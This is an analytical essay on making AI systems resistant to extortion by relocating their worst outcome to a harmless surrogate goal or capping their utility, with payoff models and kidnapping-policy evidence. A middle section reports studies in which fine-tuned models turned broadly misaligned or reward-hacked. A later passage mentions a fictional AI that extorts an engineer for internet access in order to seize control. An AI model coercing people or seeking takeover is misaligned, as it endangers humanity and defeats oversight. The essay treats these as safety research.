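# Threat leverage and realized harm when an AI's worst outcome is moved away from extreme suffering

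## Threats against an AI and the proposal to change what it fears most

An AI that acts on human values ranks outcomes roughly as humans do, with extreme suffering at the bottom. Anyone who wants something from such an AI, such as a government, a criminal or another AI, can then threaten to cause extreme suffering unless the AI gives way. Relocation is a proposal to make such threats less dangerous by giving the AI a new worst outcome that humans do not mind. The AI's designers rank this outcome at or below the ones humans dread and hope that threateners will threaten to cause it instead of extreme suffering.

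According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 in unpublished work at the Center, which studies worst-case outcomes of AI. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered something similar. The term "surrogate goal", meaning an added goal of preventing something harmless, comes from Tobias Baumann's 2017 blog post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In Baumann's example, Alice is vulnerable to death threats from an extortionist, so she changes her goals to care even more about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If this works, the extortionist threatens to make the sphere instead. Baumann doubts that people can change their goals this way, although he wonders whether strong reactions to flag burning are a similar phenomenon. Designers could build such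 a goal into an AI from the start. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) gave the post one of six awards in the first round of their AI Alignment Prize.

### Why only differences in utility matter

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. An action's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. An agent that follows a utility function picks the available action with the highest expected utility. Here, an AI "fears" an outcome if its utility function assigns that outcome a very low number, which doesn't imply that the AI has feelings.

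An AI's utilities have no meaning on their own. Suppose an AI assigns 0 to carrying on undisturbed, −10 to handing over some money, and −200 to suffering the harm a threatener has threatened. It believes there is a one in ten chance that the threatener will follow through if it refuses. Refusing then has an expected utility of −20 and paying has −10, so the AI pays. If we add 500 to every utility, the three outcomes become 500, 490 and 300. Refusing now has an expected utility of 480 and paying has 490, so the AI still pays, even though none of the outcomes has a negative utility. Multiplying every utility by the same positive factor wouldn't change its choice either.

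The AI's response depends on how the drop of 200 compares with the 10 it would lose by giving in. The drop is the utility gap (T), which is the utility the AI loses, by its own utility function, if the threatener carries out the threat, compared with the threat never having been made. Renaming the worst outcome "zero" leaves this gap unchanged, so it gains designers nothing. Putting a floor under the utility function would help because it shrinks the gap, and Baumann credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a proposal of that type. Relocation keeps the utilities of the old outcomes and adds a new outcome that is as bad or worse.

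### What makes a threat, and why threateners sometimes carry one out

People use the word "threat" loosely, even for a firm's promise to cut its prices if a competitor does, which the firm would want to do anyway. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), picks out a narrower class of threats, in which the threatener has no incentive to perform the act either before the event or after it. For example, a driver who threatens to ram a car that will not give way does so to get the road, and a collision would only wreck his own car. He therefore has a reason to commit himself in advance to ramming the other car, and to make sure the other driver knows it.

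Schelling argued that, for deterrence, no threat is too large, because the threatener never has to carry out a threat large enough to succeed. Size is a drawback only when it makes the threat hard to believe. A threatener who expects to win therefore has little reason to threaten a mild outcome rather than extreme suffering.

Some threats still fail, and Schelling's essay contains several reasons why a threatener might then carry out an act that no longer serves any purpose. He may have misjudged the target and committed himself to a demand that the target would never accept. Both sides may have committed themselves at the same time, as when two people bargain by letter and their final offers cross in the post. He may have staked his reputation. An insurance company that deals with thousands of claimants, for example, has to sue when it has said it will, because future claimants will see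 whether it does. Or he may have handed the matter to an agent whose pay depends on following through. Once a threat has failed, both sides would like to undo the commitment, but they disagree on how and may not manage it in time.

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. But Anthony DiGiovanni, in work that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists for 2026, suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot. If so, an AI's threats would be easier to believe and harder to call off.

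Leverage is how much a threatener can get an agent to concede by threatening it. Realized harm, measured as the human loss (H), is how much humans lose, by their own values, if the threatener carries out the threat. In Schelling's account, a threat can extract a great deal if everybody believes it, yet hurt no one beyond the concession itself.

Schelling also noted that a kidnapper can expect no ransom if he cannot communicate with the family. Decision theorists worry about extortion that needs no message, between agents that can predict each other, for instance by running accurate simulations. One agent commits to punishing refusal because it predicts that the other will foresee this and concede, so being unreachable does not protect the target.

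### Yudkowsky's patch

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article for the website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2017) approached the issue from a more general worry. He defines a hyperexistential risk as an AI outcome worse than everyone being killed quickly. His principle is that the design of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be far from any design that carries such a risk, meaning that no small change would turn one into the other.

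An AGI that contains and maximizes V, the complete and exact human value function, would still pose two dangers. The first is that a single sign error would make it maximize −V and seek out whatever humans most want to avoid. The second requires no malfunction. Unless the AGI is immune to extortion, the most effective threat against it is the global minimum of V, because it ranks that outcome lowest. This gives a threatener who wants only money or territory, and cares nothing about human suffering, a reason to prepare to bring about that outcome.

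Yudkowsky thought designers could tolerate being close to some kinds of bad design. A calculator that correctly adds 17 and 17 is close to one that outputs −34, and engineers simply take care to build the right one. He argued that designers can do little more than take the same care with ordinary extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is a short step from one that destroys it. Fates worse than death are a much smaller target. Most simple goals, pursued by a powerful AI, would lead to everyone's death but nothing worse. An AI can aim at the very worst outcomes only if it in some way identifies them, so he thought designers could stay well clear of that whole region of possible designs.

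The patch he considered is to give the AGI the utility function

U = V + W,

where W makes one peculiar event the worst thing that can happen. The event is that somebody writes a particular string on a piece of paper: the output of SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into a fixed-length code, for the text "Nopenopenope", plus 17. Nobody would write this by chance, so W should hardly affect the AGI's ordinary conduct.

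The term deflects extortion, because the most effective threat would now be to produce the papers. It also limits the damage from a sign error. If a cosmic ray flips a bit and the AGI starts to minimize U, it fills the universe with paper. Yudkowsky compared this outcome to paperclips, the stock example of a worthless thing that a misdirected AI might turn the world into. The outcome is harmless only in a relative sense, since a threatener who prints a few sheets kills nobody but an AI that converts all matter to paper kills everyone.

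For the second purpose, it matters how W changes with the number of papers, as well as how low it can go. Suppose a unit of matter lowers U by v if the flipped AGI uses it to cause suffering, and by w if the AGI uses it to make the papers. If w is larger than v, the AGI uses all its matter to make paper. But if W depends only on whether at least one such paper exists, the AGI prints a single sheet and devotes the rest of the universe to minimizing V. The tiled universe in Yudkowsky's example therefore requires a W that keeps falling as the number of papers grows. Baumann likewise recommends, for threats, a penalty that grows with the size of the platinum sphere. A threatener who wants to raise the stakes can then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat, as he otherwise might.

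Other utility functions would also reduce the harm from a sign error. Baumann quotes one from Armstrong, which picks two excellent outcomes and assigns 1 to the first, −1 to the second and 0 to everything else. Maximizing and minimizing this function both lead to good outcomes, under certain assumptions about which mixtures of worlds an AI can bring about. However, a mediocre world and a terrible one both score 0, so an AI with this function would not prefer one to the other.

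Yudkowsky rejected the patch because he expected the AGI to delete W from any successor it built. He preferred to keep the dangerous information out of the AGI altogether. An early AGI with limited tasks would never represent human values in full, and the people labelling its training examples would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". Flipping the sign of its utility function would then pick out no outcome worse than paperclips. A reader of Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* doubted that this is possible, since learning what people value seems to reveal just as much about what they disvalue. For example, finding out whether someone values being free of pain requires comparing it with pain. Another commenter there objected that an AI that cannot tell death from worse than death will be indifferent between them if it ever has to choose. Relocation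 avoids this problem, because V stays inside U and the AI still prefers the lesser catastrophe.

### Sign errors in practice

A flipped sign has produced something like Yudkowsky's scenario on a very small scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers were training a language model on human ratings when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the penalty that keeps a model's output close to natural language, so the model kept writing fluently while training pushed it toward the lowest possible ratings. The researchers had told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished.

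The raters' instructions had specified what should get the lowest rating, and the faulty training process taught the model to produce it. If the instructions had reserved the lowest rating for a meaningless string, the model would presumably have learned to print that string instead, a small-scale example of W's second purpose.

Later experiments showed that a model can turn broadly bad without any such bug. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, whereas it had given none before the training. With GPT-4.1 the rate was about 50%. The effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, did not appear when the user in the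 training examples asked for insecure code on purpose, say for teaching. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect in reinforcement learning, where the model received only a single number for each answer from a grader that rewarded wrong ones.

The nearest thing to a reversed sign is a result in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026), a study of reward models, which score answers to guide the training of other models. A reward model that had never preferred harmful advice was trained on 1,000 pairs of answers from one field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer treated as the better one. It then preferred harmful advice in 86 to 97% of test pairs from seven other fields, compared with about 10% for a control model trained only to prefer politeness. The reversal was only partial, however. Before the training, sound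 advice scored on average 37 points above harmful advice; afterwards, harmful advice led by about 3 points. A full change of sign would have put it 37 points ahead. On open-ended questions outside the advice fields, the retrained models preferred the harmful answer in only 17% and 37% of pairs.

Researchers disagree about how stable the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on surface features of the training data. The recovery they saw after just 40 good examples largely disappeared once they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the behaviour of one model to a small set of internal directions that existed before the harmful training. Suppressing them throughout that training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7%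 to zero. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared eight models across thirteen training sets and found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways.

This is decent evidence for half of Yudkowsky's premise, that a short path leads from a well-behaved model to a badly behaved one. It is much weaker evidence that the path ends at −V, because Betley and colleagues describe the bad behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, while a minimizer of human values would pursue a specific goal.

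### What the patch could change

Extortion does not depend on any such accident. If an AI holds V exactly, its utility gap equals the human loss (T = H), because whatever the AI loses by its own values, humans lose by theirs. Adding the term W makes T and H differ. If someone threatens to print the papers, H is close to zero, while T is as large as the designers made it when they chose W. Baumann did not expect his version to stop the payments, since Alice now finds the prospect of the sphere appalling and might still hand over her money. But the papers may also take fewer resources to produce than mass suffering, or be easier to threaten without provoking a response, and the AI may bargain differently once it has something new to dread. Does the patch change the threatener's leverage over the AI, or the realized harm when a threat fails and the threatener carries it out?

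## Payoff models: what sets the size of a demand and what sets the damage

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threat as a two-player game, so leverage and harm can be calculated separately. The AI, as the target, moves first and decides whether to give in to a demand of size R. If it refuses, the threatener decides whether to carry out the threat, which would reduce the AI's payoff by T and the threatener's by C. If the threatener backs down, neither side loses anything. Baumann assumes that T is larger than both R and C. The game leaves out the humans whose interests the AI serves, so the last column below adds them.

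| What happens | AI | Threatener | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gives in | −R | +R | −R |
| The AI refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | −T | −C | −H |
| The AI refuses and the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −R in the humans' column is correct only if whatever the AI hands over is worth as much to the humans as to the AI.

### When the AI gives in

Solving a game like this starts with the last move. After a refusal, the threatener can carry out the threat and lose C, or walk away and lose nothing. If C is above zero, he walks away, so the AI, foreseeing this, refuses. In *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, Shavell and Spier (2002) likewise found in their own model that someone who cannot commit himself gets no money from a threat he would lose by carrying out. If carrying it out would benefit him, his success depends on whether he can repeat the threat after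 the victim has paid.

A threat that would hurt the threatener to carry out works only if the target has some reason to believe it. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) listed four ways to give the target that reason. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he would lose by backing down, make the target unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or either appear irrational or actually be so.

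Baumann uses uncertainty. In his second version of the game the AI doesn't know what carrying out the threat is worth to the threatener. It might be worth something, for instance because of his reputation, and then he will do it. If P is the probability of this, refusing costs the AI P × T on average, so it gives in when

R < P × T.

With T = 100 and P = 0.1, the AI gives in to any demand below 10 and refuses anything above. A threatener who demands 15 gets nothing and carries out the threat one time in ten. Threats can therefore fail and cause real damage even when both sides act sensibly.

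### The demand formula

This condition sets a maximum for the demand but doesn't determine its size. Baumann calculates the size by treating the threat as a negotiation and applying the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics. The rule selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains relative to having no deal.

With no deal, the AI expects to lose kT and the threatener kC, where k is the credibility of the threat (Baumann writes α). If the AI pays R instead, it gains kT − R by dealing. The threatener gains kC + R, because he receives the payment and also avoids the expected cost of following through. The product is

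(kT − R)(kC + R).

Its derivative with respect to R is (kT − R) − (kC + R). Setting this to zero gives

R = k(T − C)/2.

This demand leaves each side better off than no deal by the same amount, k(T + C)/2. The execution cost C lowers the demand because the threatener also stands to lose if the talks fail.

The formula does not include H. The demand depends on what the AI and the threatener each stand to lose, so human suffering affects it only as far as the AI's utility function reflects that suffering. Even when T equals H, the size of the human catastrophe affects the demand only through T. In Baumann's model, adding a surrogate goal changes the payoffs only in the branch where the threatener carries out the threat. Measured by the original goals, a default threat causes a loss of T in that branch, and a surrogate threat causes no loss.

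Baumann calls it debatable whether he has chosen the right no-deal point, and says that he cares mainly about the qualitative behaviour. An older model makes a useful check, since it reaches a demand without the Nash rule. In 1976 the economist Reinhard Selten modelled kidnapping for ransom, and Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017), in *Kidnapping model*, restate his game before extending it. The kidnapper names a demand D and the family makes an offer. If the offer falls short, the kidnapper may kill the hostage in anger, against his own interest, with probability a × (1 − offer/D), where a lies between 0 and 1. The police catch him with probability q, and if he has released the hostage for a ransom, the family then gets its money back. If the family loses W when the hostage dies, the kidnapper's best demand is

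D = a/(1 + a) × W/(1 − q).

This is the largest sum the family will pay in full. With a = 0.5, q = 0.1 and W = 100 it comes to about 37, and doubling W, the family's loss, doubles it. The hostage isn't a player, so the harm of death to the hostage counts only as far as the family minds it. Selten's formula therefore has the same gap as Baumann's, because the ransom depends on how much the payer dreads the outcome, regardless of what the outcome does to anyone else.

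Another weakness of both models is that their solutions don't explain how often threats are carried out. In Selten's solution the family pays in full and no hostage dies, and in Nash's the bargainers always strike a deal. The explanation has to come from outside the solutions, such as from misjudgement or bad communication.

### Relocation in numbers

Suppose, for example, that C = 10 and k = 0.5, and that the AI gives in to nine of every ten threats and the threatener carries out the tenth. The expected human loss per threat is then 0.9R + 0.1H.

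In the first case, the AI shares human values, and the threatened outcome is worth −100 to both the AI and humans (T = H = 100). The demand is 0.5 × 90/2 = 22.5. Humans lose an average of 20.25 from concessions and 10 from executed threats, for a total of 30.25.

If the AI is given a harmless outcome that it dreads exactly as much, and every threatener switches to it, T is still 100 and the demand is still 22.5, but H is zero. Humans' expected loss falls by a third, to 20.25, and the threatener is no worse off.

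Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, describe the same result in a business setting. A competitor threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's company unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about the competitor burning $100 as about the adverts. The competitor can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of driving Bob out, but if the threat fails, Bob suffers no harm. They insist that the agent must care about both outcomes equally and that both must cost the competitor the same.

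Relocation can leave humans worse off if designers go beyond the first equality and choose an outcome that the AI dreads far more than anything real, as they might to be sure of attracting the threats. If they set T at 200 and leave H at zero, the demand rises to 0.5 × 190/2 = 47.5 and the expected human loss to 42.75. Nobody suffers from an executed threat any more, but the AI gives up so much more at each concession that the loss is greater than if the designers had left it alone. In this example relocation stops being worthwhile once T passes about 144. In Selten's model a larger W also makes kidnapping profitable in cases where it wasn't before, so overweighting could well bring more threats as well as bigger ones.

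Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that equal weighting also has a drawback, because it gives the threatener no reason to prefer the harmless threat. If half of the executed threats still hit the original target, the expected loss is 25.25 and half the benefit is lost. They suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to default threats, though this would change how it behaves toward a threatener who never notices the surrogate goal.

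### Armstrong's cap

Relocation is meant to reduce H without changing T. Stuart Armstrong's proposal in *Change utility, reduce extortion* is meant to reduce T. He presents it as a crude hack for a friendly AI (one that shares human values) whose utility function U has no lower limit. A hostile AI could threaten such a system with unlimited disutility.

Armstrong's first step is to estimate a level z below which U would never fall "naturally" or "realistically". Incompetence or indifference could not push U below z; some AI would have to arrange it deliberately. And the chance of getting there by accident has to be exceedingly small. He places z very low, so that even human extinction lies above it. The designers then replace U with

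U′ = max(U, z),

which equals U above z and stays flat at z below it. A threatener gains nothing by threatening anything worse than z, since the AI no longer registers the difference. Because U almost never falls that far by chance, the distortion should hardly affect the AI's ordinary conduct.

In the example, suppose the cap reduces the AI's possible loss from 100 to 30. The demand drops to 0.5 × 20/2 = 5. If the threatener scales the threat down to the level the AI still responds to, H is 30 and the expected human loss is 4.5 + 3 = 7.5. If he doesn't, because he hasn't heard of the cap or can't reduce the damage his weapon would do, H stays at 100 and the expected loss is 14.5.

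| Design | T | H | Demand R | Expected human loss per threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 100 | 22.5 | 30.25 |
| Relocation, equal weight | 100 | 0 | 22.5 | 20.25 |
| Relocation, too much weight | 200 | 0 | 47.5 | 42.75 |
| Cap, threatener scales down | 30 | 30 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Cap, threatener does not | 30 | 100 | 5 | 14.5 |

The cap does much better on these figures because most of the loss in the first row comes from concessions, and only the cap makes concessions smaller. But the table leaves out a drawback of the cap. The AI is indifferent among outcomes below z, so if a threatener has already pushed the world below that level, the AI will not spend anything to stop him making it ten times worse. It would still try to get back above z, as Armstrong notes, but it would accept any gamble with some chance of doing so, however terrible the other result. The commenter who raised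 the same objection to Yudkowsky's preferred design also applied it to single lives, arguing that the AI would refuse a severely ill person who begs to die because of the small chance that the patient might enjoy life again.

Armstrong saw the problem with the flat part and drew a second curve, U″, which makes z − 1 the threatener's best target and still has the AI rank the outcomes below it in the right order. To do both, the AI must treat z − 1 as the worst outcome of all, even though the outcomes below it are really far worse. Taken literally, that gives an AI at z − 1 a reason to let things get worse. Armstrong admits that the utility is "weird" around z and relies on the AI almost never being there by accident, but a threatener would aim for exactly that point.

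Readers of the post found another way around the cap. T is the difference between the AI's current utility and the level the threatener can reduce it to, and a floor fixes only the lower end. A threatener could let the AI prosper and then threaten to take the gains away. If the AI in the example becomes 70 better off while the floor stays the same, T returns to 100 and the demand to 22.5. One commenter proposed an upper limit on utility as well. Armstrong disliked this because an AI with a ceiling would almost certainly never achieve anything above it. Another reader thought the AI should not grow past the dangerous level until it was sure that the extorter could do nothing about it.

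Designers could use both devices. Baumann wrote in his original post that surrogate goals are compatible with any other measure against extortion. With T capped at 30 and a harmless outcome placed at that level, the demand is 5, H is zero and the expected loss is 4.5, the lowest so far. The AI would still be indifferent among real catastrophes worse than the cap.

### Which assumptions drive the numbers

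The execution rate matters most for relocation, which helps most when bargaining often breaks down and threateners carry out their threats. If they carry out one threat in a hundred instead of one in ten, the expected loss without any change is 23.3, and relocation reduces it by 1, or about 4%. If they carry out half, the expected loss is 61.25, and relocation reduces it by 50.

The same rate determines how many extra threats relocation can attract before its benefit disappears. At 10%, the benefit disappears once threats become about 1.5 times as frequent (30.25/20.25). At 1%, an increase of less than 5% cancels it, whereas at 50% the number of threats would have to grow more than fivefold. The table holds the number of threats fixed, so other models are needed to determine whether relocation invites more of them.

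The example gives the harmless threat the same credibility, k, as the terrible one, but people may find it easier to believe that someone will print a sheet of paper than that he will torture a population. If k rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the demand rises to 33.75 and relocation gains nothing. Lowering the execution cost, C, affects the demand much less. Even a drop from 10 to zero raises it only from 22.5 to 25.

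The even split comes from the Nash rule. A threatener who could dictate terms would ask for nearly everything the AI was willing to give up, which is kT, or 50. The expected losses would then be 55 without relocation and 45 with it. H would still not affect the demand, however the two sides divided the surplus.

### Testing the model against Baumann's factors of extortion

In two further essays, Baumann discusses what makes extortion work. They are informal and cover some factors that the game has no symbol for, which makes them a good test of the game.

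*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* illustrates three ratios with one example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she demands $1,000. The first ratio is Alice's possible gain divided by her possible loss, 1,000/500 = 2. The second is what Bob loses by paying divided by the further loss he avoids, 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11. The third is the damage to Bob per dollar of cost to Alice, 10,000/500 = 20. Baumann expects extortion to work well only if all three ratios are favourable, meaning that the first and third are above 1 and the second is below 1. If the button cost Alice $5,000, for example, the first ratio would fall to 0.2, because she would be risking five times what she stood to gain.

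In the notation used here, the ratios are R/C, R/(T − R) and T/C. H is again absent, and relocation with equal weight leaves all three ratios unchanged, but the cap does not. With T = 30 and R = 5, the threatener risks 10 to gain 5, so the first ratio is 0.5, and by Baumann's rule of thumb many threateners wouldn't bother. The table leaves out this benefit of the cap.

The other essay, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, makes the model look too simple. H does not appear in the demand formula, but it can affect the demand indirectly, because C and k may depend on what the threatener threatens to do.

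Retaliation is the clearest case. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. This is equivalent to a game in which Bob has no button and Alice's destroys $2,500 of her money and $11,000 of his. Her ratio of gain to loss falls from 2 to 0.4, but with k = 1 the demand given by the formula falls only from $4,750 to $4,250. Retaliation works mainly by deterring people from making threats.

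Much of the retaliation that deters threats of mass suffering would come from outsiders who are appalled by mass suffering, and few of them would retaliate over a harmless surrogate such as a sheet of paper. Baumann distinguishes disapproval of extortion in general from disapproval of the particular act threatened. He values the first partly because it also protects agents with rare values, whose losses leave most people indifferent. An AI with a surrogate goal is such an agent. Moving its worst outcome to the surrogate therefore loses whatever protection came from horror at the act, leaving only the protection that comes from hostility to extortion. To keep C the same, designers would have to find a harmless act that would leave the threatener as badly off, all consequences included, as carrying out the terrible one.

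Reputation affects both sides. Carrying out a threat can make a threatener look ruthless, which helps a mafia boss, or untrustworthy, which can lose him future trade. Baumann expects the second effect to dominate in most cases but isn't sure. For the target, giving in invites others to make threats, so a $10,000 demand can cost much more than $10,000. If every concession in the worked example cost humans 1.5 times the sum paid, relocation would still save 10 per threat, but out of a total of about 40 instead of 30.

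The model includes the effects of prediction in k, which it treats as a given number, but the direction of those effects is unclear. If two AIs can read each other's code, the threatener might see that the target will refuse and so make no threat. Baumann finds it just as plausible that the threatener commits first and the target, seeing this, gives in. He also mentions an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage, because the better predictor can see the other's commitments and has to adapt to them.

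Several threateners might compete for the same victim, each making a bigger threat than the last, and some may follow through because the victim cannot satisfy them all. Baumann tentatively doubts that this competition would work well for the threateners, because a victim facing many demands has more reason to refuse every one of them. If it did happen, the execution rate would go up, and relocation helps most when that rate is high.

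### Demands cannot exceed what the AI controls

Extreme suffering on a large scale might be worse than the loss of everything a given AI can hand over, and the formula doesn't account for this. Suppose T and H are both 10,000, but the AI controls assets worth only 100. With C and k as before, the formula gives a demand of 2,497.5. The AI couldn't meet that demand, so the threatener asks for all 100.

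Without relocation, the expected human loss is now 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090, and with relocation it is 90. Relocation therefore removes 92% of the expected loss instead of a third, and threats would have to become about twelve times as frequent to cancel the benefit. Overweighting becomes harmless because the AI is already handing over everything, so doubling T cannot extract more. A cap at 30 does badly here unless the threatener scales down the threat. The demand is only 5, but the occasional executed threat still causes a loss of 10,000, so the expected loss is 1,004.5.

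Relocation's value thus depends heavily on how large the catastrophe is compared with what the AI can give away. It helps most in the worst cases that worry its supporters, and least when someone makes a modest threat against an AI that has a lot to give away.

Designers can also lower the limit. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob has a PhD instead of money and that Alice's button would annul it and wipe it from his memory. She can hurt him badly but cannot extort him, because he has nothing she wants. Knowledge is harder to hand over than money, and an AI without authority to transfer funds or grant access would be a similarly unrewarding target. Access can be worth more than money, though. In one of Baumann's fictional cases, an AI demands that an engineer connect it to the internet so that it can take over the world. Giving in would take the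 engineer little effort, but humanity would lose everything, so the assumption that humans lose the same R as the one who gives in fails in this case.

### Refusing every threat

If the AI never gives in, it concedes nothing, whatever T is. A threatener who believes this has no reason to threaten unless he would enjoy carrying out the threat or benefit from it in some other way. Refusal looks better than either relocation or a cap because it removes both the concessions and the carried-out threats.

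A threatener who wrongly expects the AI to pay may carry out the threat when it refuses. Suppose this happens after half of refusals. In the first worked example (T = H = 100), humans then lose 50 on average per threat against the refusing AI, compared with 30.25 for an AI that usually pays. Refusal is still better than doing nothing if it deters at least 40% of threats, and better than relocation if it deters about 60%. With H at 10,000 and only 100 to hand over, refusal has to deter about 78% of threats to be better than doing nothing and more than 98% to be better than relocation.

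Governments have tried refusing to pay kidnappers, with discouraging results. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the major western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms, but only the United States and Britain kept to it. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, looked back on more than four decades of work on hostage cases, much of it at the RAND Corporation. In the early 1970s, RAND's researchers found little correlation between how a government negotiated and whether kidnappers struck again. Jenkins gives three reasons why the policy may fail to deter: kidnappers may not know about it, may not believe it, or may not care. They had some reason not to believe it, since the United States secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages out of Lebanon. And some kidnappers want publicity, or make demands they know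 a government will reject so that they can blame it for the killing. In Baumann's terms, they gain from carrying out the threat, and an AI's policy on giving in would be irrelevant to threateners like them. Catching the kidnappers and breaking up their groups seemed to reduce kidnapping most.

New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers at least 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage from 2001 on. Citizens of countries that make concessions didn't appear to be taken at disproportionately high rates, but outcomes after capture differed sharply by nationality. Among Americans, 43% died, remained in captivity or were unaccounted for, compared with 19% of all Western hostages. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 25% of the Americans and 33% of the Britons.

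We can't tell from these numbers how many Americans would have been kidnapped if Washington had paid ransoms, and America's role in the world makes its citizens attractive targets whatever its policy. Most kidnappers also know much less about a government than an advanced AI might know about another AI. But the pattern matches the model's prediction that when threateners doubt or ignore a policy of refusal, threats continue and more of them end in harm.

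Better information might not solve this. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong imagines an extorter with twenty targets. If one resists, the extorter carries out the threat against it and the other nineteen give in, so he might even hope for one refusal. A principled refusal protects the target when there is no audience, but when other targets are watching, the extorter may carry out the threat even if he knows for certain that he will get nothing from this one.

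*how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends giving in at random, rather than always refusing, but rarely enough that threateners lose on average. In the first worked example, a threatener demands 22.5 and always carries out the threat if refused, losing 10 by doing so. He loses on average if the AI gives in less than about 31% of the time. The author expects smart agents to foresee this and not threaten. A commenter who works with the Center on Long-Term Risk objected that the threatener has the same incentive as the target to fix a policy regardless of what the other does, so that the other has to adapt. Something has to break this symmetry, and it isn't obvious that it would favour the target. Similarly, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict for the most part, but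 finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

Refusal also leaves the threatener worse off, so he may want to punish it. Baumann worried in his 2017 post that a threatener would attack what the target originally cared about, to discourage anyone from adopting such a policy. Surrogate goals avoid this, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, because they leave the threatener no worse off. They also don't require a designer to work out who has the stronger bargaining position, as buying off threateners with a fixed payment would.

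The two policies can be combined. An AI that refuses every threat and also has a surrogate goal concedes nothing, and a threatener who misjudges it and attacks the surrogate does no damage, so the human loss in the model is zero. This depends on the threatener choosing the harmless target despite misjudging the AI. Baumann suggested introducing the surrogate goal before any policy of refusal, so that any punishment for refusing would fall on the platinum sphere.

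## Models with private information: which threat gets made

In the payoff model, relocation prevents harm only if the threatener picks the harmless target, and he will do that only if it suits him at least as well as the old one. Baumann's 2017 post lists conditions a surrogate goal must meet to attract him, including that it should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If the threatener knows things about his own costs that the AI doesn't, no surrogate goal can meet that condition exactly.

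### What a surrogate goal has to be like

The surrogate goal should be independent of the original one. If Alice, who fears for her life, chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate goal, Bob the extortionist could target both goals with a single death threat. Choosing "prevent the creation of a platinum sphere" avoids this, since making one doesn't affect Alice's health.

Bob could still threaten both death and the sphere. Baumann points out that it isn't enough for Alice to mind the sphere more than death, because Bob may want to make the largest threat he can, so Baumann's penalty grows without limit as the sphere gets larger. In the earlier example (T = 100, C = 10), the demand is 22.5. If the surrogate goal is all-or-nothing, Bob can double the stakes only by threatening death as well as the sphere, which raises T to 200, his own cost to 20 and the demand to 45. If the penalty grows, he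 can also demand 45 by threatening a sphere that is twice as bad and costs twice as much, and nobody is hurt if that threat fails.

However, an unlimited penalty could make threats involving the spheres more effective than the threats against Alice that they replace, because Alice can die only once, while a threatener with enough platinum can keep raising T. Designers would have to prevent this.

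The goal should also not affect the AI's ordinary behaviour, so Baumann chose an object that never occurs naturally. Specifying a temperature or an irregular shape would make it even rarer. He thought a dormant goal would be more elegant, with Alice minding spheres only when somebody makes them to carry out a threat. The AI would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which he considered quite difficult.

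Finally, the threatener has to believe the goal is real, since he acts on what he thinks the AI wants. Alice might be tempted to fake the goal, because if Bob believed her, he would threaten to make a sphere and she could ignore him. If he saw through the pretence, he would go back to threatening her life. If the goal is real but Bob thinks it is a trick, he will also threaten her life, and she will respond as she would have before, because her new utility function still contains her old goals.

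Alice also has an incentive to hide her dread of the sphere once it is real, because anyone who finds out can use it against her. Baumann therefore expected it to be easier to announce the change before making it, or to build an AI with the surrogate goal from the start.

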